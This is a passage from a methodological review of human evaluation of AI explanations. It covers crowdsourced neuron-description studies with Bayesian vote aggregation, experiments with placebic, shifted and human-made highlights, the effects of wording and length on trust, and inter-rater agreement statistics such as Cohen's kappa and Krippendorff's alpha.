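An image that is 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be under random sampling therefore counts for a hundredth as much. The mean and standard deviation of the labels need the same correction. If SigLIP's predictions are poor, the estimate becomes noisier, but the correction keeps it from being biased toward those predictions.

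In tests, importance sampling needed only about a thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. Sampling by activation alone, without SigLIP, did less well but still much better than random sampling.

### Workers who are wrong 13% of the time

To measure how often workers make mistakes, the researchers chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, and had nine workers label each of 300 images. The workers disagreed with ImageNet's labels 13% of the time, even though the researchers accepted only people with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%.

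An error rate of 13% is a serious problem when a concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard. A worker with this error rate would mark 87 of those 100, but also 1,287 of the other 9,900, so only about 6% of the marked images would contain a lizard. Importance sampling can make this worse because it gives a large weight to any sampled image that had a small chance of selection, so one mistaken click on such an image can distort the estimate.

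Researchers usually combine several workers' labels by averaging or majority vote. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present, given the votes. If every worker errs independently 13% of the time, the rule simplifies to

odds after voting = prior odds × (0.87 / 0.13)^(yes votes − no votes)

Each "yes" multiplies the odds by about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. The researchers set the prior probability at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. Two "yes" votes raise the probability to about 31%, and three raise it to about 75%. One vote each way leaves it at 1%.

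So even when two workers agree that there is a lizard, there probably isn't one. Multiplying all the labels by the same number doesn't change a correlation, so the labels' low values matter less than their ratios. An image with two "yes" votes counts about 31 times as much as an image with a split vote, compared with twice as much under simple averaging. With two workers, the 1% prior is therefore close to a rule that both must say yes, which probably explains why it did about as well as majority vote in the researchers' tests.

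They also tried a different prior for each image, using SigLIP's estimate of the probability that the concept was present. This was as accurate as the other ways of combining votes and cost about a fifth as much, but the researchers acknowledge that the result is no longer purely a human judgement. They limited SigLIP's estimates to between 0.001 and 0.999. Two "yes" votes raise an estimate of 0.001 to only 4%, and two "no" votes lower an estimate of 0.999 to only 96%, so at these limits two workers are not enough to reverse SigLIP's estimate.

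The assumption that workers err independently is also doubtful. Many people who don't know beetles will presumably make the same mistake about the same beetle, so three "yes" votes may be weaker evidence than 75% suggests. The researchers note that their workers' lack of expertise could favor simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge.

The main study used 90 images per description and two workers per image, which cost $0.72 per description, or $720 for all 1,000 descriptions. The researchers estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000, or 150 times as much, without importance sampling (a thirtyfold saving) and the new way of combining votes (fivefold). Labeling every image would have cost about $600,000. The fivefold saving depends on SigLIP's prior, so scores based only on workers' votes don't get the full benefit. The researchers expected those scores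 to be off by about 16% on average, compared with 12% for scores that used the prior.

### Five methods on 200 neurons

The study compared five methods on 100 random neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. DnD and MAIA use language models. MAIA is an agent that can examine images, edit them and generate new ones before it describes a neuron. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose the concept that best matches a neuron's activations. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted mixture of concepts, but the researchers limited it to one concept to make the comparison fair.

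The researchers had chosen these methods with an automated test that took labels from SigLIP instead of workers. The table shows each method's average correlation with each source of labels. The workers' figures use the 1% prior, so SigLIP did not influence how they combined the votes.

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, workers | Transformer, SigLIP | Transformer, workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
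| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| DnD | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

Linear Explanations came first on both models. Its lead over the runner-up in the workers' ratings is only 0.02 to 0.03, not much more than the standard errors of 0.011 to 0.018, so the win is less decisive than in the automated scores. All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.178 means the labels account for about 3% of the variation in a neuron's activation, although workers' mistakes probably lower this figure.

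Oikarinen and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the language-model methods did not perform best. They suggest two reasons. Both methods focus on the most activating images, so their descriptions are often too specific to cover weaker activations. The descriptions also vary more in quality, from excellent for some neurons to poor for others. Of the five methods, only Linear Explanations was designed to explain the whole range of activations, which is what correlation measures. The language-model methods might do better on the features of sparse autoencoders, which more often respond to one thing.

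DnD's large lead over CLIP-Dissect in the earlier ratings disappeared in the later study. The two methods' scores were too close to separate on ResNet-50, and CLIP-Dissect scored nearly twice as high as DnD on the transformer. It would be hard to predict these results from the earlier ones, though the studies are not perfectly comparable. The later study replaced GPT-3.5 with a small Llama model and tested only a late layer of ResNet-50, while the earlier one covered four layers and did not have workers rate the transformer.

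The automated ranking matched the workers' ranking exactly on the transformer. On ResNet-50, DnD rose from fourth to second and the others kept their order. The researchers conclude that the automated score is reliable, which is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. They tested only five methods, all chosen for doing well on the automated score, so the test can't show whether SigLIP's scores had wrongly ruled out a method that workers would have favored. Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, so it should do well when SigLIP supplies the labels. Its win with workers' labels is better evidence for the method.

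### Ratings of sparse autoencoder features

People who rate the features of sparse autoencoders often judge whether a feature is interpretable at all, rather than judging a description of it. This usually means asking whether they can think of a description themselves.

Marks, Rager and colleagues collected such ratings for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). For each neuron or feature, raters saw the words that most activated it, passages with those words shaded, and the words whose probability changed most when the researchers switched it off. The raters then wrote a description and rated interpretability from 0 to 100. The average rating was 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons, 52.8 for randomly chosen features, and 81.5 for the features that mattered most to a classifier of people's professions. Many features in that classifier's circuit detected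 gendered names and pronouns, which are easy to recognize.

The raters, whom the paper calls crowdworkers, were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety who came from ARENA's Slack channel. Marks and colleagues say this certainly influenced the results, and they expect ratings from a random group of people to vary more. Even these raters often mistakenly described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", when it responded to grammar, such as plural nouns. A rater who misinterpreted a feature this way could still give it a high score for interpretability.

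Researchers have also used ratings to compare sparse autoencoder designs. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), expert raters judged features from the standard design and a new one, the Gated autoencoder. Five people rated 150 features from one language model, and seven rated 192 from another. They saw the features in random order, without knowing which design each came from. They answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether there was an explanation of the feature's behavior, especially on its most activating examples.

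With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, the Gated features averaged 0.13 higher (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = .060). Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded only that Gated features were at least comparable to the standard ones, which is reasonable for a small study. The emphasis on top examples raises the recall problem again, because a feature can look perfectly clear at its strongest activations and still respond to many different things at weaker ones.

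Some of the same researchers later compared Gated autoencoders with two other designs, TopK and JumpReLU. Five raters judged 405 features, again without knowing which design each came from. This time they saw examples from the whole range of activations and judged whether each feature was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. The three designs got similar ratings. Showing weaker activations improved the test, because a feature that responds to corgis at full strength and to parking tickets at half strength would no longer be mistaken for a corgi feature. But raters did not have to predict anything from the short explanations they wrote, so a rater who saw a pattern that wasn't there could still answer "Yes".

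### Labels from people, truth from the model

In the redesigned image study, workers report what is in a picture, which people can do fairly well. The neuron's recorded activations then determine whether the description is right, so the workers' opinions of the neuron don't matter. Preference votes can't be checked against a record like this.

Suppose the film-review classifier has a neuron that activates on Dan's sign-off, and one method describes the neuron as "praise" while another describes it as "the words 'Five stars from Dan'". Many people would vote for "praise". In the redesigned task, some workers would mark the reviews that contain praise, and others would mark the reviews that contain the sign-off. The second set of marks would match the activations much better, so the sign-off description would win even if every worker found it implausible. This result would show what activates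 the neuron, but not whether the neuron affects the classifier's answer. Testing that requires changing the neuron's activity and observing the output.

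## Experiments that control how correct or empty an explanation is

Researchers can't check most explanations of a model's decisions against a record, the way they can check an explanation of a neuron against its recorded activations. But they can make the explanations themselves, then show one group of people correct explanations and another group explanations that are wrong by a known amount. If the ratings measure faithfulness, they should be higher in the first group. If they are the same in both groups, they either measure something else or are too crude to show the difference.

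Some researchers make explanations wrong. Others make them empty, so that they are true but contain nothing the reader didn't already know.

### Highlights that miss by a set amount

Baer and colleagues set the correctness of explanations at four levels in an experiment with 200 people on Prolific. Participants saw a jagged curve and predicted whether an AI would put it in Class A or Class B. Each curve was a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, with one peak or valley added at a random place. An added peak made the curve Class A, and an added valley made it Class B. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to pick out by eye.

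A heat map over the curve highlighted the part that the AI had supposedly used, but there was no AI. The researchers labeled each curve by its extra bump, so they knew the correct explanation of every label. For one group, the highlighted stretch matched the bump. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the bump. The heat maps looked alike in all four groups, and the researchers added some noise and blur to make them resemble real attributions.

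Participants made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The table shows their test results. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores varied, and the last column gives the number of people who could describe the right pattern afterwards.

| Overlap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the pattern |
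|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Guessing would score .500 on average. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with anything from a drop of .148 to a gain of .017. Correct highlights helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others did little better than chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right.

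After the test, participants rated five statements from a version of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. The share was still 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. About 38 people in the two worst groups thought they understood the AI, although those groups scored about 11 out of 20 on average.

The ratings did fall as the highlights got worse, but participants had spent 20 practice rounds finding out whether the highlights helped them. Most raters get far less evidence, such as a single look at a heat map before scoring it out of five, so their ratings probably follow correctness less closely than these did.

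Averaged across the groups, the five ratings correlated with one another at .65 to .83, but with participants' accuracy in predicting the AI at .24 or less. Participants seem to have formed one general impression of the explanations, which had little to do with how well they could predict the AI. The correlations between ratings and accuracy were strongest in the 100% group, at .28 to .43, and within that group they appeared mainly among people who got at least 16 curves right. These analyses were exploratory, and the one within the 100% group split 51 people into groups of 23 and 28.

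The lack of correlation in the two worst groups is weaker evidence that ratings are unrelated to accuracy than it seems, because most of the variation in those groups' scores was probably luck, which no rating could have predicted. If everyone in a group had guessed on all 20 curves, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about .11, and the actual figures were .131 and .125. The 85% group is better evidence because its scores varied more and some of its members did well. In that group, most of the ratings still had almost no relation to accuracy.

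The experiment also doesn't test the hardest case, which is how people rate an accurate explanation of a model that relies on something silly, such as Dan's sign-off. The simulated AI was always right and followed a sensible rule, so a correct explanation was right about both the AI and the task. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the two kinds of correctness separately, which would cover this case.

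### Placebic explanations

The idea of testing empty explanations comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copier if they would let the researcher go first. For a request to copy five pages, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93% when it was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier. The psychologists called this last kind of reason placebic. They thought people would consider the reason more carefully if they had more cause to.

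*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to AI. Thirty people with a background in IT used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten got explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and the app's level of certainty.

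Trust was about the same with placebic explanations as with detailed ones, and mostly higher than with none. Four people in each group that got explanations chose the salad the app recommended, and nobody did in the group that got none. Each group had only ten people, and Eiband and colleagues reported no significance tests, so the difference could be chance. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so even the detailed explanations did not describe a real process. The study's most useful contribution is its proposal that researchers compare new explanations with placebic ones as well as with none. Otherwise they can't tell whether people are responding to an explanation's content or just to getting one.

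Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, made this comparison with chess puzzles on Mechanical Turk. Participants practiced on up to ten puzzles involving two tactics, forks and pins, then tried up to five more without help. When they made a wrong move in practice, an AI assistant recommended the right one. Some participants got only the recommendation. Others also got either a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or what the researchers call an actionable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote both kinds by hand.

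The score for each puzzle rewarded speed and few moves. Scores on the test puzzles averaged 0.129 after actionable explanations, 0.110 after no explanation and 0.102 after placebic explanations. For someone who made no mistakes, these scores correspond to solving a puzzle in about 30, 41 and 48 seconds. Only the difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant. The researchers had dropped 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because the participant did not finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes.

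The ratings did not show the same advantage. Among the 96 people who filled in the final questionnaire, the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice (p = .50), satisfaction with the assistant (p = .85) or how much they thought the explanations helped (p = .21). Shymanski and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that placebic and actionable explanations are equally satisfying. But with about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. They also predicted that placebic explanations would be more satisfying than none, but the data did not support this. They suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

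The same researchers ran a better test in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). They asked 189 people on Prolific to choose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security retirement benefits. After each practice case, the placebic group read explanations such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The actionable group read that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. In the test that followed, the actionable group was off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 2.87 for the group given no explanations and 3.05 for the placebic group. Again, only the difference in error between the actionable and placebic groups was significant. The actionable group also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups.

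This time the researchers tested whether satisfaction was the same, rather than only failing to find a difference. They ruled out, though only just (p = .048), a gap of more than half a point on a seven-point scale between the placebic and actionable groups' satisfaction with the assistant. But two of the three statements behind that score were about enjoying the assistant, not about its explanations. On statements about whether the explanations helped, the actionable group gave somewhat higher ratings, and the data showed neither a significant difference (p = .09) nor equivalence. A well-worded question might therefore detect an empty explanation where a question about enjoyment doesn't.

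Even in those ratings, participants who made smaller errors on the test said the explanations had helped more (a correlation of about .32). They saw their error after every answer, so Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people were partly rating their own performance.

Placebic explanations are empty but not false, so these experiments can show whether raters notice missing information, but not whether they notice unfaithfulness. "The classifier called the review positive because the text led it to" is true of any classifier, including the one that relies on Dan. If raters don't mind an explanation like this, their satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation is informative. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of empty text on confidence, though its judges were language models.

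### Human and machine highlights

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested highlights that could not have been faithful to a model, because people had made them. They first asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and either explain their answers or highlight the words that supported them. They also used two attribution methods, conservative LRP and integrated gradients, to highlight the 15 words that mattered most to answers from BERT, an older language model. Another 136 people each judged the correctness of eight answers, four of which were wrong. The researchers told them all that the answers and explanations came from an AI, and showed each person only one kind of explanation or none.

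Participants found the human highlights more helpful than either kind of machine highlight, rating them 1.2 points above integrated gradients on a five-point scale. But highlighting only the answer where it appeared in the passage did about as well as the human highlights. This is close to a placebic explanation, since participants had already read the answer, though it did save them from having to find it.

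The human highlights did not lead to better judgments. People who saw them judged 72% of the answers correctly, compared with 81% for integrated gradients and 79% for no highlights. These differences were not statistically significant, and with about 15 people in each group, the study could not have detected small ones. The preference for human highlights shows that people can find highlights helpful when no model produced them. It doesn't show that people preferred a less faithful explanation, because the researchers did not measure how faithful the machine highlights were.

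Among people who saw explanations, those who judged the answers more accurately tended to give lower ratings. Performance correlated at -.38 with trust in the AI, -.25 with satisfaction and -.26 with helpfulness. Participants accepted 95% of the correct answers but caught only 52% of the wrong ones, so nearly all the differences in performance came from catching errors, which gave suspicious people an advantage. Trusting people would probably have done well if the AI had been right 95% of the time instead of half the time, so these results don't show that popular explanations are generally harmful. The correlations also don't show whether liking an explanation made people careless or whether careful readers were harder to please.

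The correctness of the answer affected ratings of quality and helpfulness more than the type of explanation did. Pafla and colleagues suspect that people judge highlights by whether they would have chosen the same words, and call this explanation confirmation bias. They admit they did this themselves when they looked over the machine highlights before the study.

### Errors that people notice

Some bad explanations do lower ratings. *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) reports that adding noise to the explanations that came with a search assistant's responses had small effects, but significantly lowered every rating of the responses except correctness and factuality, the two ratings most closely related to whether a response was true.

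In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people tended to trust a language model's responses whatever type of explanation came with them, but when they ranked several responses side by side, they trusted those with false explanations less. This is a point in favor of preference votes over single ratings. However, side-by-side comparison can only expose errors that people can recognize, which are usually errors about the subject rather than about the model.

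Plausible explanations don't always persuade people, either. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, asked people to judge whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave them plausible but unfaithful explanations, which it calls bogus. Participants leaned toward their own intuitions, and the bogus explanations did not simply make them follow the AI more. However, people's decisions after reading an explanation are a different measure from their ratings of it, and participants in this task had their own opinions to rely on.

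People can also underrate a good system because its explanations look strange. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A faithful explanation of an odd but accurate model would presumably have the same effect.

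### Wording, length and confidence

None of these experiments separates plausibility from fluency, which would require explanations with the same content in different wording. For example, a researcher could write two explanations of the classifier's verdict on Dan's review, one citing the sign-off and one citing "wonderful", with a smooth and a clumsy version of each. Fluency would be measured by how much raters preferred the smooth version of the same explanation, and plausibility by how much they preferred the "wonderful" explanation when both were smooth or both were clumsy.

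Few experiments on explanations come close to this, partly because fluency is hard to define. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a scheme for grading explanations, considered including fluency but dropped it because it overlapped with grammaticality and conciseness. The idea of fluency comes from machine translation, where researchers have long asked people to rate it but almost never told them what it meant.

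The closest experiments vary tone. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), language models wrote explanations in several tones for film recommendations, opinions on an issue and predictions of whether an offender would reoffend. The effect of tone on people's decisions varied by task, and older people were more easily influenced. *Impact of Tone-Aware Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites two earlier studies with conflicting results. More expressive explanations raised satisfaction and trust in one, while human-like explanations made no significant difference to perceived reliability in the other. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. So style probably matters in some settings, but there is no general figure for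 how much.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested the effect of adding prose to an unchanged explanation. The 128 participants saw charts and heat maps from standard explanation methods, with and without a description by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised people's sense that they understood by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. People who had seen the fewest such charts gained the most, as one would expect if the text taught them to read the charts. But the study did not test whether anyone understood more. It also had no placebic text for comparison, so some of the gain may come from the mere presence of a paragraph.

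Length is hard to separate from content, since a longer explanation usually contains more. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports that people gave higher ratings to longer explanations of what self-driving cars did. But other participants wrote the explanations, and those who made more effort probably wrote longer and better ones. Explanations of what would have changed the car's behavior were the longest on average but got lower ratings than other kinds, so length alone was not enough for a high rating.

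*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) found that differences in word count did not significantly predict which product people chose. It also argues against statistically adjusting for length, because giving a reason takes extra words, and removing the effect of those words would remove some of the effect of the reason.

One older experiment, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), did keep the words identical, by having some people read an explanation and others hear it. More than 85% of readers thought the longer explanations were the right length, while 78% of listeners said they should be shorter, so the difference came from how people received the explanations. For every type of explanation, at least 80% of participants said it was helpful, although some types helped people judge answers much more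 than others did.

The clearest evidence on length and confidence comes from ratings of a model's answers, not its explanations. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had three language models answer exam or trivia questions and explain each answer in nine ways, combining three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. They asked 179 people to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not go with greater accuracy. So did more confident wording. The models are now old, but the finding is about how people judge answers, which has presumably changed less.

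A method that produces long, confident explanations could therefore do well in a crowd vote without being any more faithful, so researchers comparing two methods should at least keep length and confidence equal. But wording can carry information about the model. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the stated confidence matched the probability the model gave its answer. With the models' usual explanations, people had overestimated how often the answers were right.

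## Agreement among raters, and between lay people and experts

Raters often disagree about whether an explanation is good, even when they answer the same question about it. Researchers therefore report how often their raters agreed, and readers tend to trust the ratings more when agreement is high. A raw percentage can mislead, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

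Suppose two raters each judge 100 explanations and call 90 of them good. They agree on 84, which sounds impressive. But if each had picked their 90 at random, they would both have said "good" about 81 times (0.9 × 0.9) and both said "bad" about once, for 82 agreements in all. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, exceeds the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

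κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Here it is only .11 because the two raters each rejected ten explanations but had only two rejections in common. Their ratings are therefore of very little use for finding the bad explanations.

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad explanations. If each rater had rated only 50 of the 100 explanations good and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would have been .68. So a low kappa may mean that raters are careless or confused, or that nearly all the explanations are about equally good.

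Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea but starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the ratings at random among the explanations. For the two raters above, alpha is about .12. Alpha is useful because it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with ordered scales, where a 4 against a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa also counts closer ratings as smaller disagreements, but for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends unweighted kappa to more than two raters.

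### What more raters can fix

Low agreement between raters limits how strongly their ratings can correlate with anything else. In standard measurement theory, that correlation can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability, except by chance. In the example, kappa happens to equal the correlation between the two raters' answers, so the reliability of one rater is .11. Either rater's answers could therefore correlate with faithfulness at no more than .33, even if random error were the only problem. A ranking of explanation methods based on one such rater would depend mostly on which rater was chosen.

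Adding raters helps. If the correlation between any two raters is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*k* · *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

With *r* at .11, this gives .38 for five raters, .71 for 20 and .93 for 100. So researchers can get a stable average even from raters who hardly agree, if they can pay for enough of them.

But averaging only removes errors that differ from one rater to the next. A rating can be thought of as a sum:

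rating = true quality + shared bias + individual error

Suppose the highlight on "wonderful" in Dan's film review deserves a 1 out of 5 for faithfulness, but workers find it plausible, which adds three points to everyone's rating. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, one worker will give it a 4, give or take a point, while a hundred workers will give it an average of 4, give or take a tenth of a point. Averaging more ratings makes the figure much more precise but leaves it three points too high.

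Kappa and alpha compare raters only with one another, not with the model, so they can't show whether the ratings are correct. Two raters who always choose the longer of two explanations will have a kappa of 1, even if length has nothing to do with which explanation is right.

Some disagreement among raters reflects different preferences rather than error. If half of a product's users want brief explanations and half want detailed ones, 1,000 votes will split about evenly. The company would do better to offer both than to keep collecting votes until one side is slightly ahead.

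### Agreement by the quality judged

People agree much more about some qualities of an explanation than others, which overall ratings don't show. For *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 3,500 free-text explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Five Mechanical Turk workers rated each explanation on eight criteria. About 700 people took a qualification test, the best 201 went on to trial rounds, and the researchers picked a final group of 28 by hand. An ordinary crowd would be less well prepared and would presumably agree less.

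The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the five workers, and for groups in which the language model GPT-4o replaced one randomly chosen worker.

| Question about the explanation | Five people | Four people and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer does it support? | .866 | .859 |
| Does it show how the answers differ? | .784 | .794 |
| Is it relevant? | .655 | .666 |
| How good is it overall (1 to 5 stars)? | .613 | .624 |
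| How much new information does it give? | .442 | .485 |
| Does it contain unnecessary information? | .433 | .416 |
| Are its facts generally true? | .399 | .441 |
| Is it well written? | .365 | .409 |
| Average | .570 | .587 |

Workers agreed most about which answer an explanation supported, which they could settle by reading it. They agreed least about whether it was well written, although one might expect any competent reader to be able to judge that. The mix of explanations doesn't account for the low agreement about writing. Majorities called 93% of the explanations relevant and only 72% well written, so there was more room for chance agreement about relevance, yet workers still agreed about relevance more. "Well written" covered grammar, coherence and fluency, and different workers may have cared about different ones.

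Brassard and colleagues asked crowdworkers which answer an explanation supports to check its faithfulness. If a model chose the second answer and its explanation supports the first, the explanation can't accurately describe the choice. Crowdworkers can reliably catch this kind of unfaithfulness. But an explanation that passes this check may still be unfaithful, as one citing "wonderful" in Dan's review would be.

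The collection also contains a rough test of how much fluency matters. The researchers had GPT-3.5 polish the wording of some of the worst-written explanations, with no instruction to improve the content. In CoS-E, the collection whose garbled explanations had often lost to GPT-3's, the share that workers considered well written was 34% for the originals and 72% for the polished ones. The overall rating was 1.89 stars for the originals and 2.06 for the polished ones. In another collection, COPA-SSE, the share went from 45% to 82% and the rating from 2.38 to 2.81. Good new explanations of the same kind of question, written by people, averaged 4.32. So fluency bought a fraction of a star, while better content came with a much larger gain. (The researchers polished only some of the explanations, so the groups are not perfectly matched.)

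In ACORN, a statistical model that predicted the overall rating from the other criteria relied mostly on new information (58% of the total importance) and factual accuracy (20%), with writing quality at only 7%. In the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, by contrast, workers' acceptance of an explanation correlated most with grammar and hardly at all with new information. Both studies had Mechanical Turk workers rate explanations of commonsense answers. The difference most likely comes from the workers' training and the range of explanations, since ACORN deliberately included many that contained almost no information. If so, overall crowd ratings can mean different things in different studies.

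### A language model as the fifth rater

Replacing a person with GPT-4o slightly raised average agreement, from .570 to .587, which means that GPT-4o differed from the workers no more than they differed from one another. Two other large models of 2024, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, raised it to .580, and the smaller Gemma 2 lowered it to .547. All four are well behind current models. As Brassard and colleagues point out, an increase in agreement can also mean that the model tends to agree with the majority, which would make it a good predictor of the vote without making the vote more accurate.

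The models did less well as a replacement for the whole group. The best model for each criterion had a correlation with the majority vote of all five workers that ranged from .54 for unnecessary information to .93 for whether the explanation contrasts the answers.

Adding a model to one or two human raters raised the correlation with the original majority vote by less than .02, while adding it to three lowered the correlation slightly. Two people and a model reached .83 and three people reached .89, so the researchers concluded that adding another person helps more than adding a model. That may well be true, but the comparison favors the person, whose vote, unlike the model's, is one of the five that make up the majority. A fairer test would compare both with the votes of five new people.

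### Users who split and specialists who agree

Raters can agree far less when choosing between two decent explanations than they did on ACORN's questions. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) took 58 reviews in which users of the Spotify app were confused about how to use it. A team of four requirements engineers, whose job is to work out what software should do, wrote an explanation for each review, and ChatGPT wrote another. The researchers recruited 14 users through social networks, friends and family, and asked them to choose between the two explanations without telling them who had written which.

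Users had no clear majority preference on 31 of the 58 pairs. They mostly preferred the engineers' explanation on 18 pairs and ChatGPT's on nine, and they were unanimous on only three. Fleiss' kappa was .16. The engineers' explanations got 447 votes (55%) and ChatGPT's got 365 (45%). The difference is statistically significant (p = .004), but the test treats all 812 votes as independent, even though each person cast 58 of them. A few users with a strong preference for one style could account for much of the gap.

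Even with a kappa of .16, the average vote of 14 such users has a reliability of roughly .73 by the formula above. But another study with three or four users could easily have ranked the two sources the other way round. Users often gave correctness as the reason for their choice. The researchers defined correctness as factual accuracy or, for people who didn't know the facts, perceived accuracy. The explanations were about an app's features, which a regular user can partly check. Raters are less able to check explanations of a model's decisions.

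Two specialists agreed far more closely in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an AI agent that describes sparse autoencoder features in three parts: what activates the feature, what amplifying it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. In their example, a feature responds to words about cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". The two specialists, both researchers with experience of such features, rated 40 sets of descriptions without seeing each other's ratings or the automated scores. Their weighted kappa was .841 for the plausibility of the connection, which they rated from 1 to 5.

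They also labeled each feature "Equivalent" if its input and output had the same meaning, "Shift" if the meanings differed but were linked, and "Break" if there was no clear link. They agreed on 28 of the 40, for a kappa of .576. Liu and colleagues call this substantial, although a common scale would rate it moderate. It is not directly comparable with the weighted kappa for plausibility, which gives partial credit for near misses. But when the researchers reduced the plausibility ratings to pass or fail and used ordinary kappa, kappa was still .826, so the finer label seems to have been harder to agree on.

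One of the paper's main results is that 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions have inputs and outputs with different meanings. A language model assigned the labels behind that figure, and two specialists could not agree on the same labels for 12 of 40 features, which makes the figure less certain. The effect could be small, because some of those disagreements may have been between "Shift" and "Break", which both count as different.

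The gap between the lay raters' .16 and the specialists' .841 may not be due to expertise. Liu and colleagues chose features with low, middling and high scores, which guaranteed some obvious failures and successes, while many of the Spotify pairs were probably close. Both specialists had also co-written the paper, so they would have shared an understanding of the rating scale that outside specialists might not. Working together may also have raised agreement in the Spotify study, where eight requirements engineers from one company reached a kappa of .49 when choosing between statements of what the app should explain. However, they judged different texts from the ones the users saw.

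### Experts in the subject

"Expert" can mean someone who knows the subject of a task, such as an ornithologist, or someone who knows how models work. An ornithologist can tell whether an explanation of a bird classifier's output is right about the bird, but knowing about birds doesn't help them tell whether it is right about the classifier.

Morrison and colleagues tested the first kind of expertise in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They asked 136 people with different levels of expertise to identify birds with an AI's help. Some of the explanations were wrong, including some that came with correct advice. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, incorrect explanations made people's identifications less accurate, especially those of non-experts. This makes sense, because the errors were inconsistent with the images, and someone who knows the species is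 better able to notice when an explanation doesn't fit the bird.

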